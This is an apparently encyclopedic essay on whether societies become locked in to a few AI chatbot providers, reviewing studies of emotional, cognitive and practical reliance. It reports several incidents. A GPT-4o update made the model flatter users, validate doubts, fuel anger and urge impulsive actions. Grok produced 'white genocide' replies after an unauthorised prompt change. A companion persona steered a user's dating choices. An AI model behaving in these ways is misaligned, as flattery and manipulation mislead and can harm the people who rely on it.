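# Societal lock-in to a few conversational AI providers

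## What the lock-in claim says

Conversational AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions, write text and hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them for help with tax forms, homework, computer code, medical worries and loneliness. The lock-in claim is a prediction that whole populations will come to rely on a few companies for these services and will find it hard to leave them, while those companies' decisions shape what people believe and how they act. The reasoning draws on the economics of switching costs, which dates from the 1980s, on psychology, and on newer research into how AI affects opinion.

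A woman in Michigan who goes by Rae shows what the claim could mean for one person. She has four children and sells handmade jewellery. O'Farrell's *Saving My AI Boyfriend* describes how she began by asking ChatGPT about her taxes, her divorce papers and a trademark for her business. She then asked about diet and skincare, and eventually used it mostly for company. She called the persona Barry and came to think of him as her husband. Barry also did the family budget and planned road trips past the one restaurant chain where her autistic son will eat. When she asked for help with a dating profile, Barry advised her not to date yet. But Barry's encouragement also led her to contact her mother and sister after years of silence, according to BBC News' *She didn't expect to fall in love with a chatbot* (2026).

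Barry ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Rae could not get the newer model to play Barry, so she tried two competitors, Claude and Le Chat. She eventually built her own website, getting up at two in the morning while the children slept, and moved her saved conversations there. The BBC reports that Barry is now "not quite the same".

Few users are in her position. OpenAI said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But her case clearly raises the questions of what a provider could change and how hard it would be to leave. OpenAI could change nearly everything about Barry or remove him entirely. Any competitor could probably have taken over helping with the budget and the road trips the same afternoon, but recreating the companionship took weeks of night work and only partly succeeded.

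### Who decides how an assistant behaves

An assistant is the product a person talks to, such as ChatGPT. A model is the trained system that produces the replies, and one assistant may run several models over time. A provider is the company that runs the assistant and decides which models it offers and how they behave. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it made no change for the time being to its API, which programmers use to connect their own software to its models. ChatGPT and GPT-4o both remained available, but Rae could no longer use GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

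Providers can set a model's behaviour at several points. The deepest is post-training, the later stage of training that shapes the model's manner, values and refusals. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* (2026) is a long description of the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and it describes its content as directly shaping Claude's behaviour. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that it separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults such as tone, which users can change.

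A change in training can reach a huge number of people within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began to reverse the update three days later. OpenAI had not intended any of this, so the episode is evidence of how many people a provider's decisions can affect and how poorly the provider can control their effects.

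The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the provider gives the model and that users usually do not see, is quicker to alter. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, one opens every conversation in Claude's own apps and encourages, for example, factual and objective discussion. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models, but many chats run on unpublished versions. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that had bypassed its code review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose, which is a useful promise because the company is able to do so.

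The provider also chooses which models are available, the decision that affected Rae, and designs the assistant's memory, which is what the service stores about a person and uses in later replies. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Are Charting a Path to Lock Users in for Life* (2025), Tennessee's attorney general Jonathan Skrmetti and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier imagine a parent who asks ChatGPT about a daughter's cold and later asks what to do in Nashville. The assistant suggests the zoo and leaves out the bars, which is helpful, though the parent never asked it to filter the suggestions. CJR (2026) raises the possibility that such tailoring could shield people from the truth.

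### Reliance, dependence and leverage

Reliance means regular use of an assistant for something a person would otherwise do alone, with other people or with other tools. Dependence is reliance so deep that losing the assistant causes distress, or leaves the person less able than before they used it. *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* (Jones, 2026) describes two users who illustrate the difference. Chris Smith, a trucking manager in Oklahoma, still talks to his ChatGPT companion but no longer takes it on dates, and he credits it with helping him pay off debt and treat his girlfriend better. Abbey, a single mother, is working with a human therapist to cut her use from fifteen hours a day to eight. She also says the conversations helped her recover from an abusive relationship, so even a case that looks like dependence can have benefits.

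Dependence in this sense is not a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of twelve studies, which found that the research does not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction. Dependence also doesn't have to be emotional. A bookkeeper who could once reconcile accounts without an assistant, but no longer can, fits the definition too.

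Concentration is the degree to which use falls on a few providers. How high it is depends on whether one counts the assistants or their suppliers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that several models may share one cloud company or one chip supplier, so many different assistants can depend on very few companies.

A switching cost is anything a user loses or must spend by moving to another provider, whether money, time, data or attachment. For people who use AI at work, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists chat history, connections to other software, and the credentials and access policies that go with them. As an example of attachment, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, found that users copied old conversations into new accounts to continue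 with the same characters.

Leverage is a provider's ability to change what users believe, choose or do because they rely on it, whether or not it uses that ability. Unused ability counts because the definition follows an old idea in sociology, that power lies in controlling something another party values. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply this idea to memory: a firm that can recall every conversation has an advantage over a customer who has forgotten most of them, even if the firm is benevolent and never exploits it. This definition makes leverage easy to attribute to a company, and proving that a provider has it does not establish that anyone's mind has changed.

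### Three kinds of lock-in

User lock-in means that a customer stays with a provider because leaving is too expensive or difficult. Skrmetti and Frazier describe lock-in as something companies do by putting up artificial barriers. Companies do this, but a customer can also be stuck because of a habit or an affection that nobody designed as a barrier. Either way, the firm gains power over its existing customers. Economists expect firms to "invest then harvest", courting customers while they are free to choose and profiting from them once they are not. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) applies this pattern to AI.

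Societal lock-in is a state in which a whole population keeps relying on a few providers even when most people would prefer another arrangement. Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values or beliefs becomes dominant and stays so for a very long time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) uses "lock-in" in roughly the second sense, with the alternatives dwindling until they are marginal or gone.

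User lock-in, societal lock-in and value lock-in can occur separately. A two-year phone contract locks in a user, but the population as a whole still moves between carriers as contracts run out, and nobody's values are at stake. Now suppose that everyone could switch between three assistants in a minute, for free, but all three carried advertising most people hated and a fourth would cost too much to build. Users could leave any one provider but not the three as a group, so there would be societal lock-in without user lock-in. If the three assistants also presented every side of every argument fairly, there would be no value lock-in either.

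Value lock-in does not require a provider. Qiu and colleagues give geocentrism as an example of a false belief on which a population can converge, and it dominated European astronomy for well over a thousand years. In their mathematical model, many people consult one AI adviser, which learns from their opinions and broadcasts a blend of them back. People mistake the blend for independent evidence and so count their own opinions twice. Whether the group settles on a falsehood depends on how many people take part and how much they and the AI trust each other. It does not depend on how hard it is to leave the AI, which the model leaves out, so if the model is right, people could lock in a belief through an assistant they were free to quit at any time.

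### The argument, premise by premise

The full claim links reliance to lasting influence in five steps. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Many people come to rely on assistants. Counting users will not settle this, since people use plenty of things they would hardly miss. It is more informative to take the assistant away, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did with 625 ChatGPT users. Distress or lost skill in such an experiment would support the premise. If people simply ask a colleague instead, as some of these participants did, their reliance is shallower than it looked.

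2. The reliance falls on a few providers. Large market shares would support this, and so would outages that stop work in many trades at once. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) warns that health care, finance and education may all come to lean on the same small set of companies, so that one failure spreads. On the other side would be widespread multi-homing (using two or more competing services side by side), newcomers who win users, and heavy use of open-weight models, which people can download and run without the provider's permission.

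3. Leaving costs more than most users will pay. The best evidence would be people who prefer a competitor and stay put anyway. Mere staying is ambiguous. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites an estimate that moving usage to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year, and attributes the failure to move partly to migration costs, but also to reliability, which is just a good reason to stay. It adds that a large enough price gap would overcome the costs. Google has built tools that bring memories and chat histories from other assistants into Gemini, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The New AI Chatbot Battleground* reports. For companies that write their own software, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that dependence on AI suppliers binds fairly loosely, because several offer comparable models and the code is portable.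 *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further: users mostly stay because moving is a hassle, and AI agents can take over the hassle. A lot turns on whether that is true. Rae did move her files, and the files were not the whole of what she was afraid of losing.

4. Providers' decisions therefore change what users believe, value and do. Experiments could show this by varying an assistant's instructions at random and checking whether opinions move and stay moved. Effects that fade within days would count against it, as would users who notice a slant and discount it. The "therefore" is also too quick. Reliance and costly exit give a provider the opportunity to influence people, and whether it succeeds is a separate matter. As Qiu and colleagues note, influence need not be harmful or irreversible even where it exists.

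5. The arrangement outlasts attempts to change it. Here the evidence would be laws, boycotts and well-funded competitors that made no difference, or, against the premise, ones that did. Assistants have been in wide use for only about four years, so there is little to go on. GPT-4o supplies a scrap for each side. In August 2025 complaints from users got it restored to paying customers, and six months later OpenAI withdrew it despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures.

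### Electricity and newspapers

OpenAI expects AI to become a foundational technology comparable to basic internet infrastructure. Electricity is an older example that helps to test these definitions. Most households in rich countries rely on it for almost everything, have one set of wires to the door, and are in trouble within hours of a power cut. The arrangement would survive a good deal of public anger. So the premises about reliance, concentration, costly exit and persistence all hold. The supplier even has some leverage over behaviour, since people turn the heating down when the tariff rises. But it cannot affect what anybody thinks about immigration or marriage. Since a society can be locked in to its electricity company and keep all its disagreements, the premise about beliefs and values needs separate evidence.

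A newspaper is the reverse. Its editor chooses what to report and how, and regular readers may well absorb some of the slant. But they lose little by switching to another paper, and they can also read two, so an editor who strays too far from their views will drive them away.

A provider can keep users who are free to leave if they don't notice its influence on them. The ability to switch protects newspaper readers partly because every subscriber gets the same page, so a competitor can point out its slant. An assistant writes a separate reply for each person, sometimes drawing on memories that no outsider can inspect, and a user who doesn't know that the replies lean one way has no reason to leave. Switching costs therefore matter most for influence that users have noticed and dislike.

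## Emotional reliance

People rely on an assistant emotionally when they regularly go to it for comfort, company or help with their feelings, and would otherwise get these from other people or cope alone. Neither heavy use nor enjoyment is a good indicator of this reliance. A programmer may keep ChatGPT open all day and feel nothing about it, while someone who writes to it for ten minutes before bed may rely on it heavily. Most people also enjoy plenty of conversations they wouldn't miss. Addiction involves a loss of control, which many people who rely on an assistant emotionally never experience. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic use as a pattern that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life.

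The lock-in argument holds only if emotional reliance is common. It would be much stronger if reliance tended to deepen into dependence, so that losing the assistant hurt users.

### Who turns to an assistant for company

Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). But 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without such a friend had used an AI companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have a close friend. In most countries, companion users were more likely to rate the companionship medium than high or low, though nearly half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship highly. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier on average, but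 Gallup warns that it cannot tell from its data whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

Other surveys give quite different numbers. In New Zealand, Netsafe (2026) found that 30% of the young people it surveyed had used AI for advice or emotional support. A Surgo Health study found that one in eight young people turn to AI for mental health, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. An American survey found that about three-quarters of teenagers had used an AI companion. The figures depend a lot on what counts as a companion and whether trying one once counts as use.

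Emotional use looks much rarer in message counts than in surveys. An analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, found that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. The two findings are compatible, because someone who asks for advice about a break-up in March and for recipes the rest of the year counts as an emotional user in a survey even though few of their messages are about relationships.

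The most detailed study of conversation logs is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and pet names. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among its thousand heaviest users on at least one day. The vast majority of conversations contained no emotional cues. According to OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), even among the power users only a small group showed these cues in a large part of their conversations, and these people were also more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

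The study cannot show how small that group is among all users, because it sampled only people who used voice and selected the heavy users by rank. Its data are also from late 2024, and many of today's users joined later. OpenAI employees did much of the work. They had access to logs that outsiders never see, but their employer had a stake in the answer.

### How a complaint becomes a habit

Suppose a nurse comes off a night shift after a row with her sister. Nobody else is awake, so she tells an assistant about it. The reply is instant, long and sympathetic. A week later the assistant still has the sister's name and the history of the quarrel stored, so talking to it takes less effort than ringing a friend who would need the whole story. By spring she opens the app before thinking about whom to call, including on some nights when a friend would have picked up.

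Psychologists often explain this with attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their carers. In this theory, someone close provides comfort in distress and a secure base from which to face everything else. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, review research in which people sought the same things from AI. The bonds grew gradually through confiding, trust and routine, and were most likely to intensify when people were lonely or distressed. Sahandi and Banks's own analysis of 467 American and British adults who use AI socially found that people could feel very close to an AI without believing it had a mind, and that practical use and intimacy went together. Rae's use of Barry for both the family budget and comfort fits that pattern.

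It is harder to establish which of the nurse's steps produces the effect. The best long-run evidence concerns Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, from film heroes to therapists and romantic partners. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of its American users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They asked how much the chatbot was part of users' daily lives (intensity), how much they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it.

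Initial intensity of use was the best predictor of later behavior. Of two otherwise similar users, one who began a standard deviation higher in intensity was on average 0.43 standard deviations higher a year later. That user also sought more companionship (0.32) and confided more (0.28). Confiding at the start predicted somewhat more confiding later (0.14) but no increase in intensity or companionship seeking. If that holds elsewhere, the nurse's routine use matters more than what she confided on the first night.

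Of the 439 participants who returned to the study, 108, about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI, which is some evidence against the lock-in claim. The odds of still using it nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. But people who had come mainly for companionship were about as likely to quit as those who had come for entertainment, curiosity or work.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person (a coefficient of −0.17 for intensity), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a tiny effect on well-being, about −0.02 standard deviations. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the researchers measured chatbot use, social time and well-being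 in the same survey. A bad winter, for example, could have reduced social time and well-being and increased chatbot use.

Nearly two-thirds of the original sample never returned, mostly because they had left Prolific, the website used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and less intense use than those who didn't. The researchers' statistical correction accounts only for the differences they measured.

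### Giving people a chatbot and taking it away

Experiments can avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves how to use a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the controlled trial that accompanied OpenAI's analysis of its logs. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned the topic, which was either anything the person liked, a daily personal prompt such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal prompt such as how historical events shaped technology. The main measure of dependence, scored from 1 to 5, covered distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it.

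Neither a warm voice nor personal conversation increased dependence, though both might be expected to. For the same amount of time spent, people with the expressive voice ended slightly less dependent than people using text (a coefficient of −0.11), though the advantage of voice faded among those who talked longest. Personal prompts also produced slightly less dependence than a free choice of topic (−0.06), but slightly more loneliness. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence.

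People who talked longer each day ended up more dependent, lonelier and less sociable. This finding is the one most often used to argue that chatbots cause harm, but it is also the one the trial supports least, because participants chose how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked more. Participants' scores at the start predicted their scores at the end far better than anything about the chatbot did. Average dependence was only 1.45 after the first week, and the average participant talked for little over five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about anyone like Rae. It also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in loneliness across the whole sample over the four weeks could be due to the holidays or the season.

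In a smaller experiment from 2024, 89 people were told to use an assistant for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for things like talking through personal struggles, while another 60 used AI and the internet as they normally would. The first group grew more attached to the AI, but neither group became measurably more dependent. Suh and colleagues followed up with 114 of the participants a year later and found no reliable difference between the groups in dependence, problematic use or loneliness. Groups this small could reveal only a fairly large effect, but five weeks of assigned emotional use doesn't seem to have made people dependent.

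Zhao and colleagues instead took AI assistants away from people who already used them, assigning 306 active ChatGPT users to go without for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. This group also saw more people in person (up 0.18 standard deviations) and felt slightly better supported. Two weeks after the ban ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

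Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3% of the topics in their conversations, so this result isn't proof of emotional reliance. The ban seems to have restored ordinary contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or working through an idea with a colleague. An assistant can therefore displace company even when people don't turn to it for company. The effect was larger for people who had held an account longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. That would make sense if people gradually lose the habit of asking each other, although long-standing users may differ from newcomers in other ways.

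The more telling result for dependence is that going without assistants for two weeks had no significant effect on people's emotions or general well-being. When participants were asked how their social lives had changed, 42% of responses described improvement, 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed results. If losing an assistant caused most users real distress, two weeks should have been long enough for it to show.

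The researchers, however, admitted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who couldn't face parting with their assistant. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about ordinary users but almost none about the most attached. It also has more routine weaknesses. A fifth of participants dropped out, more of them from the one-day group, which stood to earn a bonus of under $6, compared with $80 for the full two weeks. About a fifth of those in the two-week group who finished had cheated at least once. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers to a questionnaire about loneliness.

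### What the dependence scales measure

Most figures for dependence come from questionnaires that psychologists adapted from work on gambling, gaming, smartphones and unhealthy relationships. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) gave 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 items from several of these questionnaires and also asked whether they felt dependent on AI chatbots. The 74 who said they did disagreed, on average, with the items meant to detect dependence.

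When asked to explain themselves, these users said they used a chatbot many times a day and for everything, saved effort with it, and handed over their learning and decisions to it. Several feared they were losing skills. They differed from other users in how often they used the chatbot, but not in how long each session lasted. Current laws on companion chatbots, however, focus on long sessions.

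Milton and colleagues conclude that the scales miss something, which is probably right. But both the scales and the young adults' own accounts show little emotional dependence. The typical self-described dependent user *strongly* disagreed with being emotionally dependent and with being unable to bear losing access, and only five of the 74 used AI for purposes such as talking to favourite characters. There were exceptions, such as one participant who felt a need to talk to a chatbot to feel better whenever a strong emotion such as anxiety came on. The mismatch is over a more practical sort of dependence, which the scales were not designed to measure.

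Some researchers object to applying addiction research to AI use. Ciudad-Fernández, Von Hammerstein and Billieux, whom Milton and colleagues cite, warn that this risks treating ordinary behaviour as a disorder. Such critics want clear evidence of impaired control, distress and harm to the rest of a person's life before anyone speaks of addiction. The review of twelve studies that found no distinct addiction to AI is consistent with their view.

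The scores in Suh and colleagues' follow-up give the critics some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, average problematic use was 1.62. Seven of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint, but none averaged as high as "somewhat agree". People who had dropped out since the original experiment were more likely to have had a mental-health condition, so the true level of problematic use may be higher.

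But the same study suggests that emotional use deserves separate attention. Participants who had been keener on AI for any reason in 2024 reported more problematic use a year later, and using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for about three times as much of that link as frequency of use did. This was true even of people whose original motives were practical. Part of the result may be circular, because the problematic-use scale itself counts turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

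### What users get from it

People turn to assistants for comfort because it often helps, at least for a while. Suh and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. They also cite structured mental-health programmes that reduced anxiety and improved well-being, most clearly among lonelier people and those with little support. In Sahandi and Banks's data, users who were closer to their AI felt much more cared for and connected in that relationship, but their general loneliness barely differed from that of less attached users.

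These benefits do not contradict the abstinence experiment. A conversation with an assistant can make one evening easier, and a year of such evenings can still leave someone with fewer people to ask. Which effect is larger presumably depends on what the person would have done instead, since the assistant does not displace anyone when there is nobody to call. MindSite News quotes a researcher who thinks the main reason young people turn to AI may be that they have no alternative when they need support. Some of the young adults in Milton and colleagues' study used AI when no human was available, and one credited its feedback with making them more sociable.

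### Attached to what?

For emotional use, the first premise of the lock-in argument is true of a large number of people. If only 1% of a billion users relied on assistants for comfort, that would be ten million people. But it isn't true of the typical user, since most people seem to use assistants for other things, and the people Zhao and colleagues studied did fine without them for two weeks. Dependence seems rarer than reliance, though the people likely to be dependent are the hardest for studies to reach.

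Even strong attachment does not obviously tie users to a company, and there is little sign that they feel affection for the provider itself. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users and found that both power users and ordinary users were sensitive to changes in its voice or personality, power users slightly more so, which suggests an attachment to how a particular model talks. The teenagers who copied old conversations into new accounts wanted to keep a character and a shared past. People grieved for GPT-4o even though ChatGPT and OpenAI carried on as before.

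However, the provider controls the model and stores past conversations, so it can benefit from a user's attachment even if that attachment has nothing to do with its brand. It can also destroy the attachment by changing the model's personality, which removes a reason to stay. Three-quarters of Sahandi and Banks's participants named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion. Participants had 1.67 companions on average, so some are already attached to more than one.

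The abstinence experiment blocked all assistants at once, so it can't show how easily one would replace another. A much better test of lock-in would block only ChatGPT and measure how many people were content with Gemini by the end of the week.

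## Cognitive and practical reliance

Most people use assistants to get things done, so losing one might not upset them but could still leave them less capable. Cognitive reliance means letting an assistant do the remembering, reasoning or judging that a person would otherwise do. A lawyer who asks Claude to weigh both sides of a case relies on it in this way, though she could still do the job if Claude went down. Practical reliance means that work or a service stops when the assistant does. A shop that routes every customer message through an assistant relies on it practically, even if the staff would write better replies.

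In psychology, cognitive offloading means using an external aid, such as a shopping list, to reduce mental effort. Its effect on a skill varies from person to person. An accountant who hasn't done long division for twenty years could probably recover the skill in an afternoon. A translator who has let an assistant draft everything for years may have lost a skill that would take months of practice to regain. A student who has never written an essay without ChatGPT has no earlier skill to recover. All three would struggle at first if the tool failed, so early difficulty reveals little about whether a skill went unused, was lost or was never learned.

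### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy until 28 April. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used the ban to measure what software developers lose without ChatGPT. The study covered 88,022 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared changes in the public work of those in Italy with changes among similar users in France and Portugal. It measured output by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes into a project.

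During the ban, Italian output fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries. Among novices, the quarter of developers who had joined GitHub most recently, it fell by 15.2% (margin of error about 8% to 22%). More experienced developers' output did not change significantly. In the four weeks after ChatGPT came back, novices still produced about 8.5% less than before the ban, though the evidence for this drop is weaker (significant only at the 10% level).

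Novices evidently benefited a lot from ChatGPT within four months of its launch. But losing any useful tool lowers people's output, whether or not their skills have declined. The data begin in February 2023, so they don't include the same novices' output before ChatGPT existed. Lost skill is also a poor explanation for the slow recovery, because the novices had ChatGPT back by then. The recovery may have been slow because they had abandoned some projects during the ban.

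Another study of the same ban found nearly the opposite for beginners. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracked more than 36,000 developers for four working days before the ban and four after it began. Less experienced Italian developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their work rose. Experienced developers did slightly worse at routine jobs such as fixing bugs. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), estimated that Italian output fell by about 50% over the first two working days.

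The length of the study period can't fully explain the conflict, since Bonabi and colleagues got a similar average result when they looked only at the first week. The studies also used different measures. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted everything the developer did, so a beginner who worked on more days but finished less would look more productive by the first measure and less productive by the second. The two teams also chose different comparison countries. The longer study is better evidence about reliance, because four days in the week before Easter is very little time to observe software development. But results that vary this much from one ban are a reason not to treat 15.2% as precise.

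The teams even disagree about whether Italians could have switched to another chat assistant. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were available, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had launched in Europe. Some people got round the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, kept working, but output fell by a similar amount in programming languages it supported and in those it didn't, so few developers seem to have used it as a substitute. An Italian who lost ChatGPT today could open Gemini within a minute. The ban is therefore better evidence about losing chat assistants in general than about losing one provider.

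### Four days without, and four hours

Output counts don't measure what people do when they get stuck. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea went without language models for four working days and kept diaries. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher. The researchers had screened them for frequent use and dependency, so their experience is evidence only about heavy users.

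Participants mostly kept working, but more slowly and to a lower standard. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. The English teacher worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Others put tasks off until the four days were over. Several disliked asking colleagues, and one feared looking like a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Two who did ask people found them more helpful than the AI, which fits the abstinence experiment, where participants returned to ordinary contact.

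All ten participants in the study by Oh and colleagues said that language models had held back their skills. The developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due, because she had never done one without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn. By her own account she never acquired the skill, and the developer may not have either. But participants also felt that they understood their work better without AI and that it was more their own. Oh and colleagues think the disruption participants experienced without AI reflects work reorganised around instant help, and they warn against reading it as proof of declining skill. The study had no comparison group and no test of ability, so it can't show whether participants' skills declined.

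Unplanned interruptions are usually much shorter. On 25 November 2026, ChatGPT had an elevated error rate for 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). The fault affected ordinary conversations, the web version of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and ChatGPT Work. In Berlin it lasted most of the working afternoon, from 12:49 to 17:13, although the tracker's worst rating was only that some users reported problems. Oh and colleagues describe a failure a year earlier at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, that disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. Switching to a second assistant helps when the fault is at OpenAI, but not when both assistants depend on the supplier that failed.

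There is no measurement of how much work either outage stopped. A student can probably wait four hours to start an essay. A business that answers urgent enquiries through ChatGPT can't wait that long, and it can keep working only if someone on shift still knows how to answer them without it.

### Learning with an assistant

Experiments that take the assistant away before a test are the best way to find out whether people learn less with it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes one of the largest, which involved roughly 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye. Students who had unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising maths did 48% better than the control group in practice but 17% worse on an exam without AI. A tutoring version that used guidance from teachers and withheld answers avoided part of the harm.

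*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in adults within 15 minutes. In the first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the others worked alone. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

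A design flaw probably caused much of that gap. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not from the group with AI. Their second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, screened everyone with a test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, also found that people did worse once they no longer had the AI.

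How people used GPT-5 seems to have mattered a good deal. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so the comparison doesn't prove that asking for answers lowered scores, though the groups had scored about equally on the opening test. Fifteen minutes is too short to forget how to add fractions. More likely, people who copied answers missed the practice and then didn't feel like making an effort, especially as they weren't paid for correct answers.

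People who miss practice for years could fail to learn a skill at all. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* analyses millions of answers on a commercial maths platform over nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students began to spend less time on problems in plain text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems in supervised tests. The researchers couldn't observe who used a chatbot, but it is hard to think of another explanation for this pattern.

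Other experiments find that AI helps people learn. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford collected 1,686 papers for AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026) and judged only 52 able to test cause and effect. They may have missed some, since a language model did the first screening and most of the papers were preprints. In one of the 52, American undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar technical subject with AI knew more than those with traditional resources, immediately and a week later. In another, on programming, beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but understood little of the result.

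The economist Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic. He read 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and classed 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative, which was better than he had expected. In case researchers had buried unwelcome results, he checked the 14 studies that had definitely published their plans in advance and found that nine were positive, almost the same proportion. Summaries of this field need care, because an audit described in Barshay (2026), *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, found serious flaws in research combining the results of earlier studies. Deming avoided some of these problems by reading individual experiments, but a count of positive studies doesn't measure how large or lasting the gains were.

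The results conflict largely because the studies test different things. Some test a tutor that sets exercises and checks answers, while others test a chatbot that does the homework. The comparisons also differ, and it is easier to outperform a textbook than a good teacher. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. The advice to give hints before answers is also doubtful. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation at once learned more than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints, so the content of the help may matter more than its order.

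Deming is more pessimistic about what happens when people use assistants as they please, which is the important question for lock-in. He calls the status quo in classrooms the worst way to use AI. At Brown University, students in a course that supposedly banned AI averaged 96% on a take-home exam. When the professor moved the final exam to a supervised room, the average was 49%, even though many students had dropped the course. Any difference in difficulty between the exams was surely too small to explain the gap.

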